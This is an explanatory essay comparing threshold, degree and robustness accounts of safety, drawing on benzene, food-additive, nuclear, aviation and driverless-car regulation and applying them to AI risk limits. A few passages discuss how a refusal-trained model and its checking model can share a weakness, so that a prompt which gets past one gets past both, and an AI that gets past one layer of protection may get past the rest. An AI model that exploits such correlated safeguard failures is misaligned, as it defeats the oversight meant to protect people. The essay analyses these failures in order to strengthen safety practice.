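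The two sides in the benzene case estimated the danger very differently. An industry witness estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one death per 90,000 workers a year. OSHA cited a study of about 600 people in which leukaemia killed seven more than expected over 25 years, or roughly one per 2,100 people a year, though at higher exposures than those of 1980. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed with Stevens, wrote that "perfect safety is a chimera". OSHA then carried out the risk assessment the Court had asked for, and in 1987 it set the limit at 1 part per million again. The threshold view therefore didn't lead to a weaker rule, but workers waited seven more years for it.

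Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses two risk thresholds, which it published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to other industries. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

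The Court of Appeal explained that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer must therefore install a cheap handrail that would probably save a life, but needn't spend ten million pounds on a redesign to prevent a few bruises. The duty has a limit, unlike a goal of zero deaths. An employer whose risks are already below the upper line must still take the precautions this test requires, so the British system isn't purely a matter of passing a threshold.

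### The Delaney Clause

American food law took a very different approach in 1958. Under the Delaney Clause, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. The clause makes no exception for small doses or small risks, so it applies the limit view to a single hazard, cancer.

The clause was easier to comply with at first than its wording suggests. In the 1950s chemists could usually detect residues only down to about one part per million, so in practice "none" meant no detectable residue. Later instruments could detect parts per billion and less, and inspectors then found traces in the same kinds of food that had passed before. The zero limit had become thousands of times stricter, although Congress hadn't changed the wording.

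Pesticides caused the most trouble, because the clause applied to residues that became more concentrated when manufacturers processed a crop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make an exception for negligible risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the wording didn't allow one. The clause could make food more dangerous by keeping out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more harmful one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

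Congress kept the clause for other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

### Who sets the threshold?

The Delaney Clause did have the advantage that nobody could bargain over the acceptable level of risk. When a law uses the word "reasonable" or "acceptable", someone has to decide how much risk that allows, and the people who know most about a system would often profit from allowing more.

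Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that because governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, developers have been choosing for themselves while also promoting their models for military use. They criticize developers for claiming that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. They also reject the idea that a system is acceptable if it performs as well as the average human, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

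Another complaint is about when the safety target is set. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes using a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. In engineering, Khlaaf and West point out, the target comes first and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. For example, engineers use four standard levels for safety equipment. Equipment at the lowest level may fail up to one in every ten times it is needed, and equipment at the highest level up to one in every 10,000. If engineers chose the level after seeing the test results, almost any equipment could pass.

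Khlaaf and West rely on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technical expert's role ends with estimating the risk, which is close to Lowrance's division of labour. But Starr's career shows how hard it is to stay within that role. He worked on commercial nuclear power and also recommended an upper limit for its risk, of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Although a recommendation isn't a decision, the expert's number has a good chance of becoming the rule if nobody else proposes one.

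This objection raises a serious concern about power, but it counts little against the threshold view as an account of what "safe" means. People who think safety is a limit or a quantity also need a cut-off to decide whether to use a system. The threshold view carries a special danger, though, because it makes the cut-off part of the word's meaning. A developer can lower its standard and still call its models safe, and the public may not notice. As with Lewis's remark about Italy, a loose claim that nobody challenges makes the next one easier to get away with. Outsiders can challenge a standard only if they know what it is, so the developer should publish it before the results come in and say who chose it.

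Khlaaf and West go further and call technologists' control over these decisions a sign of an autocratic system. That seems too strong where no public standard exists yet. The benzene limit took years to settle through the proper channels, and a developer that adopts its own strict limit while a public standard is being settled is doing better than one that waits. The criticism is more convincing where a developer's standard displaces a stricter one already in force, which Khlaaf and West fear will happen in defence.

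### Small risks that add up

Repeated risks are also a problem for a threshold. Suppose a rule allows any act with less than a 1% chance of killing someone, and two independent acts each have a 0.6% chance. The rule permits each act on its own, but the chance that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so it forbids the two taken together.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised this problem for moral theories that forbid killing innocent people whatever the benefits. Suppose a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. A theory that permits the shot when the chance of innocence is small enough can permit shooting each of two skiers but forbid shooting both.

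Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such a theory can take only three positions. If it forbids an act whenever there is any chance of wrongdoing, it forbids nearly everything. If it forbids an act only when wrongdoing is certain, it forbids almost nothing. If it sets a threshold in between, it runs into the adding-up problem. Huemer's example is criminal trials, where courts have to convict on less than complete certainty. A court that convicts 1,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of being innocent, should expect to punish about five innocent people.

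Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, used the same arithmetic to work out how probable a signal must make something to carry the information that it is so. If 90% were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information at 91% each without carrying the two combined, because their joint probability might be below 90%. He concluded that the probability has to be 1. He replied to the worry that nothing is ever that certain partly by arguing that only some alternatives are relevant.

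Defenders of the threshold view can use this idea. If "safe" means free of all relevant dangers, and two acts are each free of them, then doing both is normally safe. But this helps only if dangers are judged irrelevant for some reason other than low probability. If an engineer ignores every danger with a probability below 1%, the combined probability of the ignored dangers can still exceed 1%.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Smith and Jackson that moral constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if innocent, but the pair has no claim of its own, so there is no reason to add the two risks together. This is a good reply about rights, and the British limits likewise cap the risk to one person. The reply doesn't help when the same person faces a risk repeatedly. A worker who spends 40 years at the British limit of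 one in 1,000 per year has about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Regulators also care about the total number of deaths, even when each victim's risk was small.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) offers a different solution, as part of a proposal to train AI systems never to do certain things, such as killing people. The AI would estimate how seriously an act can be expected to violate its duties and then round the result. The tiny risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the AI may drive. Rounding alone would let an AI split one forbidden act into many small ones that each round to zero. Barrington therefore suggests making the rounding stricter as the AI takes more risk, which in effect caps its total risk. With a cap of 1%, a first act at 0.6% leaves 0.4%, so a second act at 0.6% is not allowed.

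The 1996 pesticide law already uses a budget of this sort. The EPA must add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and household use, and must also consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It has called the total a "risk cup", and it can approve a new use only if the cup has room left. A product approved earlier may therefore keep a newer one off the market even if the newer one is just as safe.

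Someone also has to decide whose risks to count together against a limit, and over what period. The one-in-a-billion risk from Stevens's drink of water looks negligible, but five drinks a day for 70 years is nearly 128,000 drinks, with a total risk of about one in 8,000. Similarly, ten AI developers could each run an independent 0.6% risk of causing a disaster and stay within a 1% limit, while the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 6%.

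These sums assume that the risks are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 0.6% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. The chance of a failure somewhere is still 0.6%, but a failure would affect all ten hospitals. In a budget based only on the probability of failure, using the model in ten hospitals would look no worse than using it in one.

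## The view that safety is a degree of risk and should be reported as one

The probability of failure doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. If the hidden flaw would kill two patients in every hospital that uses the model, then using it in one hospital means 0.012 expected deaths, and using it in ten means 0.12. On the degree view, developers should publish figures like these instead of calling a model "safe", because buyers can't learn the expected harm from that word.

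Suppose a hospital has to choose between two AI systems that look for tumours in scans. If both makers say only that their product is safe, that doesn't help the hospital choose. But if they report that the first system misses a treatable tumour in one scan in 2,000 and the second in one in 5,000, the hospital can work out that over 100,000 scans the first would miss 50 tumours and the second 20. If the second costs £300,000 more, the hospital would pay £10,000 for each extra tumour found. The reported figure would also show the improvement if an update reduced the second system's rate to one in 8,000, whereas a maker who only calls the system safe would describe it the same way before and after the update.

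The figures don't show whether finding an extra tumour is worth £10,000. Supporters of the degree view count that as an advantage, because a developer who calls a model safe has already decided how much risk other people should bear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should instead "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

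A degree of risk can also be weighed against benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, could be before a benevolent planner would refuse to accept it in exchange for faster economic growth. Many people will find that trade repugnant, but they can't argue about its terms if they know only that one side calls AI safe and the other doesn't.

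A patient still has to accept or refuse the scan, but a cautious patient and a desperate one can use the same risk figure to reach different decisions.

### Is safety the opposite of risk?

Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, quotes two definitions of safety in its training material. The Society for Risk Analysis treats safety as the opposite of risk, so high safety means low risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as the state in which people have reduced risks to an acceptable level and keep them there. A flight whose risk is already acceptable is safe under the second definition, but reducing its risk further would make it safer under the first.

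Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst, argued in 2009 that the first definition holds only if "risk" means more than probability combined with severity. For example, two chemical plants might each have an estimated one-in-10,000 chance per year of a fatal explosion. The first estimate comes from 50 years of records at similar plants, and the second from three engineers' opinions of a new process. If risk is only probability combined with severity, the plants are equally risky. Most people would still call the first one safer, so on this definition safety can't just be the opposite of risk. Aven prefers to define risk as the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. This makes the second plant riskier, so safety can be defined as the opposite of risk.

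This saves the definition but makes risk harder to report. Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists as myths the ideas that risk equals an expected value and that probabilities can express it. If he is right, a developer has to publish a probability and also explain how much knowledge supports it. There is no agreed scale for measuring that support. Safety could therefore come in degrees without being a single quantity, and if one system has the lower estimated risk and another has the better-supported estimate, there may be no fact about which is safer.

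### How analysts build a risk figure

The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps for a reactor. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they work out which combinations of further failures, such as a pump and a valve both failing, would lead to the outcome. They calculate the probability of each combination, add the probabilities of those that end the same way, and multiply the total by the frequency of the starting event.

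Here is a small example. A chemical tank overheats about once in ten years, and it will burst if nobody and nothing cools it. An alarm calls an operator, and this safeguard fails one time in 100. An automatic cooling valve also fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the frequency of a burst is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. If a burst would kill five people, that makes 0.00005 expected deaths per year. The tank could also burst in other ways, such as through corrosion, so the analyst works out a figure for each and adds them together.

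Now suppose that the alarm and the valve rely on the same thermometer, which sticks one time in 1,000. Each safeguard still fails one time in 100 overall, so testing each one separately would reveal nothing unusual. But when the thermometer sticks, both fail together. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, so the tank will burst nearly 11 times as often, a little more than once in 10,000 years. Adding a third safeguard that also fails one time in 100 would cut the risk a hundredfold if it were independent, but by only about 7% if it used the same thermometer.

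The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and have a second model check its answers. If both models were trained on similar data, a request worded to get past one may well get past the other, so multiplying their failure rates will greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

Even for reactors, the NRC gives a range of values for each outcome rather than a single number. The further analysts follow an accident, the less certain their estimates become. They understand a reactor's protective systems well, so they can estimate the frequency of core damage fairly closely. They know less about how much radioactive material would escape, and least about how many people it would harm, which depends on things like the wind. Analysts traditionally asked what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. According to the NRC's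 *Level 3 PRA Project*, they now also ask how confident they are in those answers. This partly meets Aven's demand.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of the method for AI systems, but warns that these systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect. Both problems make it harder to list the ways a system might fail, which an analyst must do before adding up their probabilities.

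### Why a figure needs a unit

Even at a risk as low as one harm per million uses, about ten harms are expected if people use the system ten million times. If the uses are independent, the chance of no harm at all is 0.999999 raised to the power of ten million, or about 0.005%.

The choice of unit can even change which of two systems looks more dangerous. Compare a chatbot that gives advice on medicines with a specialist tool that plans laboratory experiments:

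| | Chatbot | Laboratory tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm per use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Uses per year | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Expected harms per year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Expected harms over a five-year life | 50 | 0.05 |

The laboratory tool is 100 times as dangerous per use, but the chatbot causes 1,000 times as much harm per year. The per-use figure matters to someone deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question, while a health ministry will care more about the yearly total. The figure for the system's lifetime matters most when the harm is irreversible, because even one occurrence is too many.

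An AI system that rarely fails on any single decision can still fail often, because it can make decisions very quickly. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that fails once in a billion decisions. At 1,000 decisions a second, it would fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. The paper calls these failures catastrophic, which is a large assumption, since most wrong decisions do little damage.

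An expected number of harms also doesn't show how the harms are spread. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the chatbot has a flaw that will harm every user, and otherwise it harms nobody. Over ten million uses by different people, the expected number of harms is still ten. But there is now a 99.9999% chance that nobody is harmed, and a one-in-a-million chance that all ten million people are. If a developer publishes only the expected number, the public can't tell these two chatbots apart.

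### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

American aviation's target is that a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

The one-in-a-billion target applies to each type of fault separately. Engineers started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, about a tenth of which came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight-hours for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this severity and divided the limit by 100, which gives one per billion flight-hours for each. An aircraft that meets the target can still crash more often than that because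 of other faults, bad weather or pilot error. People who apply "one in a billion" to AI usually leave out this reasoning.

The NRC set its safety targets for nuclear power by comparison with other dangers. Reactor accidents shouldn't add more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. Running the plant shouldn't add more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying from cancer. Kadak (2008), in MIT lecture notes, puts the yearly risk of dying from cancer at about 200 in 100,000, so the second target allows the plant to add about two in a million per year.

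Reactor designers can't measure such small effects on health directly, so they also work to a simpler goal, which Kadak gives as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. This goal is much looser than the health targets because a damaged core doesn't necessarily release much radiation outside the plant. Because the goal is set per reactor-year, a fleet of 400 reactors that only just met it would have one damaged core every 25 years on average.

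The NRC calls its safety targets goals, not limits, and the policy that contains them isn't a regulation. This fits the degree view, because a plant whose risk is slightly above a target isn't suddenly unsafe, and one whose risk is slightly below it still has reason to improve. Aven lists as a myth the idea that fixed criteria for acceptable risk help to achieve a high standard of safety. A company that has met the criteria may stop trying to reduce risk.

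### Proposed numbers for advanced AI

AI developers mostly don't state their risk limits as amounts. OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such a harm is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore scored it 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real danger, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold.

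In December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Russell said that people would accept a risk of human extinction from AI closer to one in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He reasoned that AI should be no more dangerous than background risks such as asteroids.

He gave a different argument for a similar figure in an interview for Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). If one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, he argued, the figure for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He compared this with estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies and concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

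That multiple depends on the period the risk covers, which Russell doesn't mention. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 times his looser limit and a million times his stricter one. If it is spread over the next ten years instead, both multiples are ten times as large.

The nuclear argument also relies on two doubtful figures. The American goal for core damage allows a risk 1,000 times higher than the meltdown figure Russell starts from, and extinction is surely more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. The asteroid comparison is better, although people tolerate that risk partly because they have had no choice.

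Estimates of the danger need units as much as the limits do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports three estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, Musk has given figures as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's outcome is broader than Hinton's, so the two could still assign the same probability to extinction. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a probability of extinction is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions and exact outcome are clear.

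Users of the forecasting site Metaculus come closer to this. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 their average estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about three percentage points due to AI. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI share is roughly one in 2,500 per year, about 40,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Even forecasters much less worried than Hinton therefore put the risk far above that limit.

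Multiplying probability by severity is also a problematic way to measure the risk of extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that extinction can seem infinitely severe, in which case any chance of it makes the expected harm infinite. Every system that might cause extinction would then look equally bad, and a safeguard that cut the chance a thousandfold would appear to achieve nothing. As a remedy, the paper proposes the British duty to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which doesn't require putting a value on humanity.

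For smaller disasters, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard, because AI companies' own thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't compare them. It measures misuse by expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, this is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, minus the damage that would have happened without AI. One benchmark is $1 billion, the damage at which SB-53, a California law on advanced AI, counts an incident as catastrophic.

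Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks, using a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which implies that public access would add nearly $70 billion of harm a year. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. They also note that California's $1 billion figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total.

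For cyberattacks, they recommend a trigger based on what a model can do rather than on a dollar amount. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete, even once, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model did this before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any figure. It is a bad sign for the degree view that people who set out to measure harm ended up relying on a test of ability. They did so openly and for a good reason, since two inspectors can agree more easily on whether a model finished the attack than on how much damage it would do.

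*The Alignment Trap* assumes that society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion or better for high-impact AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) instead leaves the number open and calls for public deliberation, because no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for a wide range of people to take part, and recommends leaving a margin for errors in the estimates.

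### Safer than what?

Developers who can't defend an absolute figure often make a comparison, such as "safer than a human driver". European transport regulators use a comparative rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Comparisons are useful because the alternative to a new system is seldom perfectly safe. Someone who refuses a driverless taxi will probably travel with a human driver, who also has accidents.

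Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. These are the company's own figures, and they cover too few miles to measure the death rate well, because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

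The human average is also a poor standard because it includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones. Drunk driving alone plays a part in about 30% of American road deaths. A car 10% safer than the average driver could easily be more dangerous than a sober driver, though Waymo's 85% is large enough that this objection doesn't apply.

A lower death rate per mile doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. If driverless taxis halve that rate but are so cheap that people travel three times as far, deaths will rise by 50%.

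The harm may also fall on different people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 15 occupants and 35 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 50, so the cars are safer overall, but pedestrians are in more danger, and most of them never chose to take part. Waymo's data on pedestrians suggest that this isn't happening with its cars. Still, a regulator can check this only if the company breaks down its figures by who gets hurt.

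Developers of the most advanced AI models make similar comparisons when they report "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline varies between developers. It can be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. A comparison with a competitor's model is the most worrying, because that model may itself be far too dangerous. The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk will be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than the last.

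## The view that safety requires more than a low probability of harm

A developer that reports its new model is only slightly riskier than the last one relies on estimates of both models' risk, and either could be wrong. On the robustness view, a system is safe only if people stay protected even when a risk estimate is wrong.

### Two systems with the same estimated risk

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety is more than the opposite of risk. On their account, how safe something is depends on how severe the possible harm is, how probable it is, and how well that probability is known.

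Suppose a hospital can sort its emergency patients with either of two programs, each estimated to make one dangerous mistake per 10,000 patients. The older program has handled three million patients and made 300 such mistakes, so its true rate is very probably between one in 9,000 and one in 11,300. The newer program's estimate comes from a simulation and a few doctors' opinions, and it could easily be ten times too low. As with the two chemical plants, the estimates are equal, but the older program is safer on the three philosophers' account.

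Aven gets the same result by counting uncertainty as part of risk. Möller, Hansson and Peterson instead include it separately in their definition of safety, so they and Aven disagree mostly about terminology.

Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that, strictly speaking, nobody can have a fully objective concept of safety, because every evaluation of risk in a real technology is an estimate. The best substitute is a concept based on shared knowledge.

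On this account, a bridge becomes safer when inspectors examine it, find no faults and change nothing, even though it is as likely to fall as before. It seems more natural to say that people now have better grounds for thinking it safe. Hansson (2006) takes a similar view in *Safe Design*. He describes reducing uncertainty as strictly a goal about knowledge, which matters because it helps people make better decisions about the danger itself.

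### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

Hansson imagines that a shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. A probabilistic risk assessment finds that the chance of its sinking is extremely low. A second calculation shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they are expected to save, and that the same money would save far more people elsewhere, so on these figures the ship shouldn't have any lifeboats.

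Hansson thinks a good engineer should install lifeboats even if calculations show that the ship is very unlikely to sink, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could be a disaster. Lifeboats are a good safeguard against such errors because they help whatever the cause of the sinking. A thicker hull would protect passengers in a collision, but not from a fire or a cause nobody had thought of.

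The argument needs a limit, though, because "the calculations may be wrong" would also justify a second set of lifeboats in case the first failed, and then a third. Extra safeguards can also be dangerous. The steamer Eastland capsized at its dock in Chicago in 1915, killing 844 people, three weeks after its owners had added lifeboats and rafts that made it more top-heavy. Engineers therefore need some idea of how likely their calculations are to be wrong, and of the expense and danger a safeguard would add.

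### Safety factors and independent barriers

Engineers have long protected people against errors in their own calculations. If a bridge has a safety factor of 2, it should be able to carry twice the heaviest load it will meet. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

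Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, but they seldom have enough data about extreme cases. Suppose the daily peak load on a bridge averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 tonnes. A bell curve and a slightly lopsided curve called the lognormal might both fit the records well. They give nearly the same frequency for loads above 120 tonnes, about 16% of days on the bell curve and 15% on the lognormal. But the chance of a load above 200 tonnes is one in 3.5 million on the bell curve and one in 6,300 on the lognormal. A designer who picks the wrong curve will misjudge that chance by a factor of about 550 and won't be able to detect the mistake from ordinary records.

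The last three items on Hansson's list are errors in the theory or in how people apply it. He doubts that a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

A safety factor usually protects against only one kind of failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge's extra strength against steady winds did not protect it when the deck began to twist.

Independent barriers offer broader protection. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If one barrier fails, the others should be enough. Hansson notes that the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment wouldn't require all of these barriers. He still considers them sensible because the copper might fail in a way the calculations left out, and the clay might then hold the waste.

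The barriers have to be independent, unlike the two safeguards that shared a thermometer. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes this point by comparing a pandemic with a model of how humanity might survive AI. Closing the border doesn't affect how often people wash their hands, so one measure can work when the other fails. The survival model has four layers of protection, each defined so that it applies only if the earlier ones have failed. To calculate the chance that all four fail, analysts therefore need to know how often each layer fails when the earlier ones already have. If every layer fails half the time regardless of the rest, all four fail one time in 16. But if any AI that gets past the first layer can also get past the other three, all four fail half the time.

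Where possible, engineers prefer to remove a hazard. For example, Hansson says they consider it better to build with fireproof materials than to use flammable ones and keep the temperature low. A fireproof wall won't burn if the cooling fails, so its safety doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how often that will happen.

### Giving the doubt a probability

Defenders of the degree view have a good reply to all this, which is that analysts can put a number on the chance of a mistake too. Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly mistaken and the real risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

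0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. If the designers improved the system until the calculation gave one in a trillion, the overall risk would fall by only about 0.01%. To get within a factor of two of one in a billion, they would have to be 99.9999% sure that they hadn't made this mistake.

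The result depends on how bad the mistake would be. If the real risk in that case were one in a million, the overall risk would be about one in 91 million. That is much lower, but still 11 times the calculated risk.

The same method can justify Hansson's lifeboats. If they cost $10 million and would save all 2,000 people on board, a cost of $1,000 million per life saved implies that the ship has a one-in-200,000 chance of sinking during its working life. If there is also a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the ship really has a one-in-ten chance of sinking, the lifeboats can be expected to save about two lives, at roughly $5 million each, which American regulators would normally consider worth paying. The example therefore refutes the practice of reporting a calculation's result as the risk when the calculation may be wrong, but it doesn't refute the degree view.

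However, nobody measured the 1% or the one in ten. If the chance of a mistake were 0.01% instead, the lifeboats would cost about $330 million per life, and the engineer would leave them out. Analysts can average several guesses into a single figure, but it will reflect their confidence in themselves more than the facts about the ship. The engineer has much better evidence that lifeboats would help if the ship sank than that the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong.

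A single figure also leaves out differences that should affect what people do. Even if the hospital's two programs had the same average risk after accounting for uncertainty, the hospital would have reason to introduce the newer one gradually, with a doctor checking every decision. Over 5,000 patients, the newer program would make about five dangerous mistakes if its true rate were one in 1,000, and probably none if it were one in 10,000. The hospital would learn almost nothing from a similar trial of the older program.

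### How easily the harm could happen

On the views discussed so far, safety requires knowledge as well as a low probability of harm. Some philosophers think the additional requirement is instead a fact about the world, that the harm could not easily happen. The Philosophers' Magazine uses the example of Alex Honnold, who climbs cliffs without a rope. He is so skilled that he probably won't fall, but he easily could, since one small slip would be enough.

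Philosophers explain this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. On the modal account, a person is safe from a harm if it doesn't happen in any close world, and in danger if it happens in at least one. A world in which Honnold's foot slips is very close.

Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety has this modal structure, not a probabilistic one. On this view, if a harm happens, nobody was safe from it, however improbable it was. As Grossi (2025) puts it in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot. Someone who is safe from each of two harms is also safe from both, whereas two probabilities below 1% can add up to more than 1%.

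Duncan Pritchard, who defends a modal account of risk, invented a pair of cases in which probability and closeness come apart. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) examine them in *Varieties of Risk*. In both cases a scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time. The first bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next lottery draw, which has odds of about one in 14 million. The second will explode only if three things happen:

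- the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs;
- the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best one by at least ten goals;
- the Queen chooses to speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech.

Pritchard stipulates that the odds of all three happening are also one in 14 million. He thinks the first bomb is clearly far more dangerous, because it would go off if just a few balls fell differently, while the second would go off only if the world were very different.

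This account also explains why backups are valuable. Pritchard (2022) says that adding a second safety system to a nuclear power station makes a disaster not only less likely but also a more distant possibility, since more would have to go wrong for it to happen.

### Normality and a survey about the bombs

Martin Smith, who co-wrote *Varieties of Risk*, has developed an alternative based on normality. He counts an event as abnormal if it needs a special explanation, not merely if it is rare. A car's failure to start is abnormal because there must be some reason for it, such as a flat battery. A particular set of lottery numbers is improbable but needs no special explanation, because some set has to come up. On this account, a harm is riskier the more normal the circumstances in which it could happen, so the first bomb is again the riskier one.

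Ebert and colleagues prefer the normality account because the modal account has trouble guiding decisions. Suppose someone is about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house that may contain asbestos. On the modal account, if the asbestos is there, the risk is as high as it can be, because the asbestos is present in the actual world, which is the closest world of all. The risk can be low only if there is no asbestos. Pritchard replies that people can still make a reasonable assessment of the risk from limited information. In *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), Smith answers that this doesn't help. Someone told to drill only if the modal risk is low would first have to be in a position to judge that the wall contains no asbestos, and then they wouldn't need the advice. The normality account avoids this problem because abnormal things sometimes happen, so the risk can be low even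 if the wall contains asbestos.

To find out whether other people share Pritchard's judgment, Ebert and colleagues described both bombs to 105 people in Britain and told them that the odds were equal. Of these, 55 preferred the second bomb, 17 preferred the first and 33 had no preference. But most people said the risk of an explosion was the same in both cases, and only about a third thought the first bomb was riskier. Of those who preferred the second bomb, 38% still called the risks equal.

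This is one small survey about one strange example, so it gives the modal and normality accounts only modest support. People may prefer a bomb for reasons unrelated to how risky they think it is.

### Does closeness only reflect doubtful odds?

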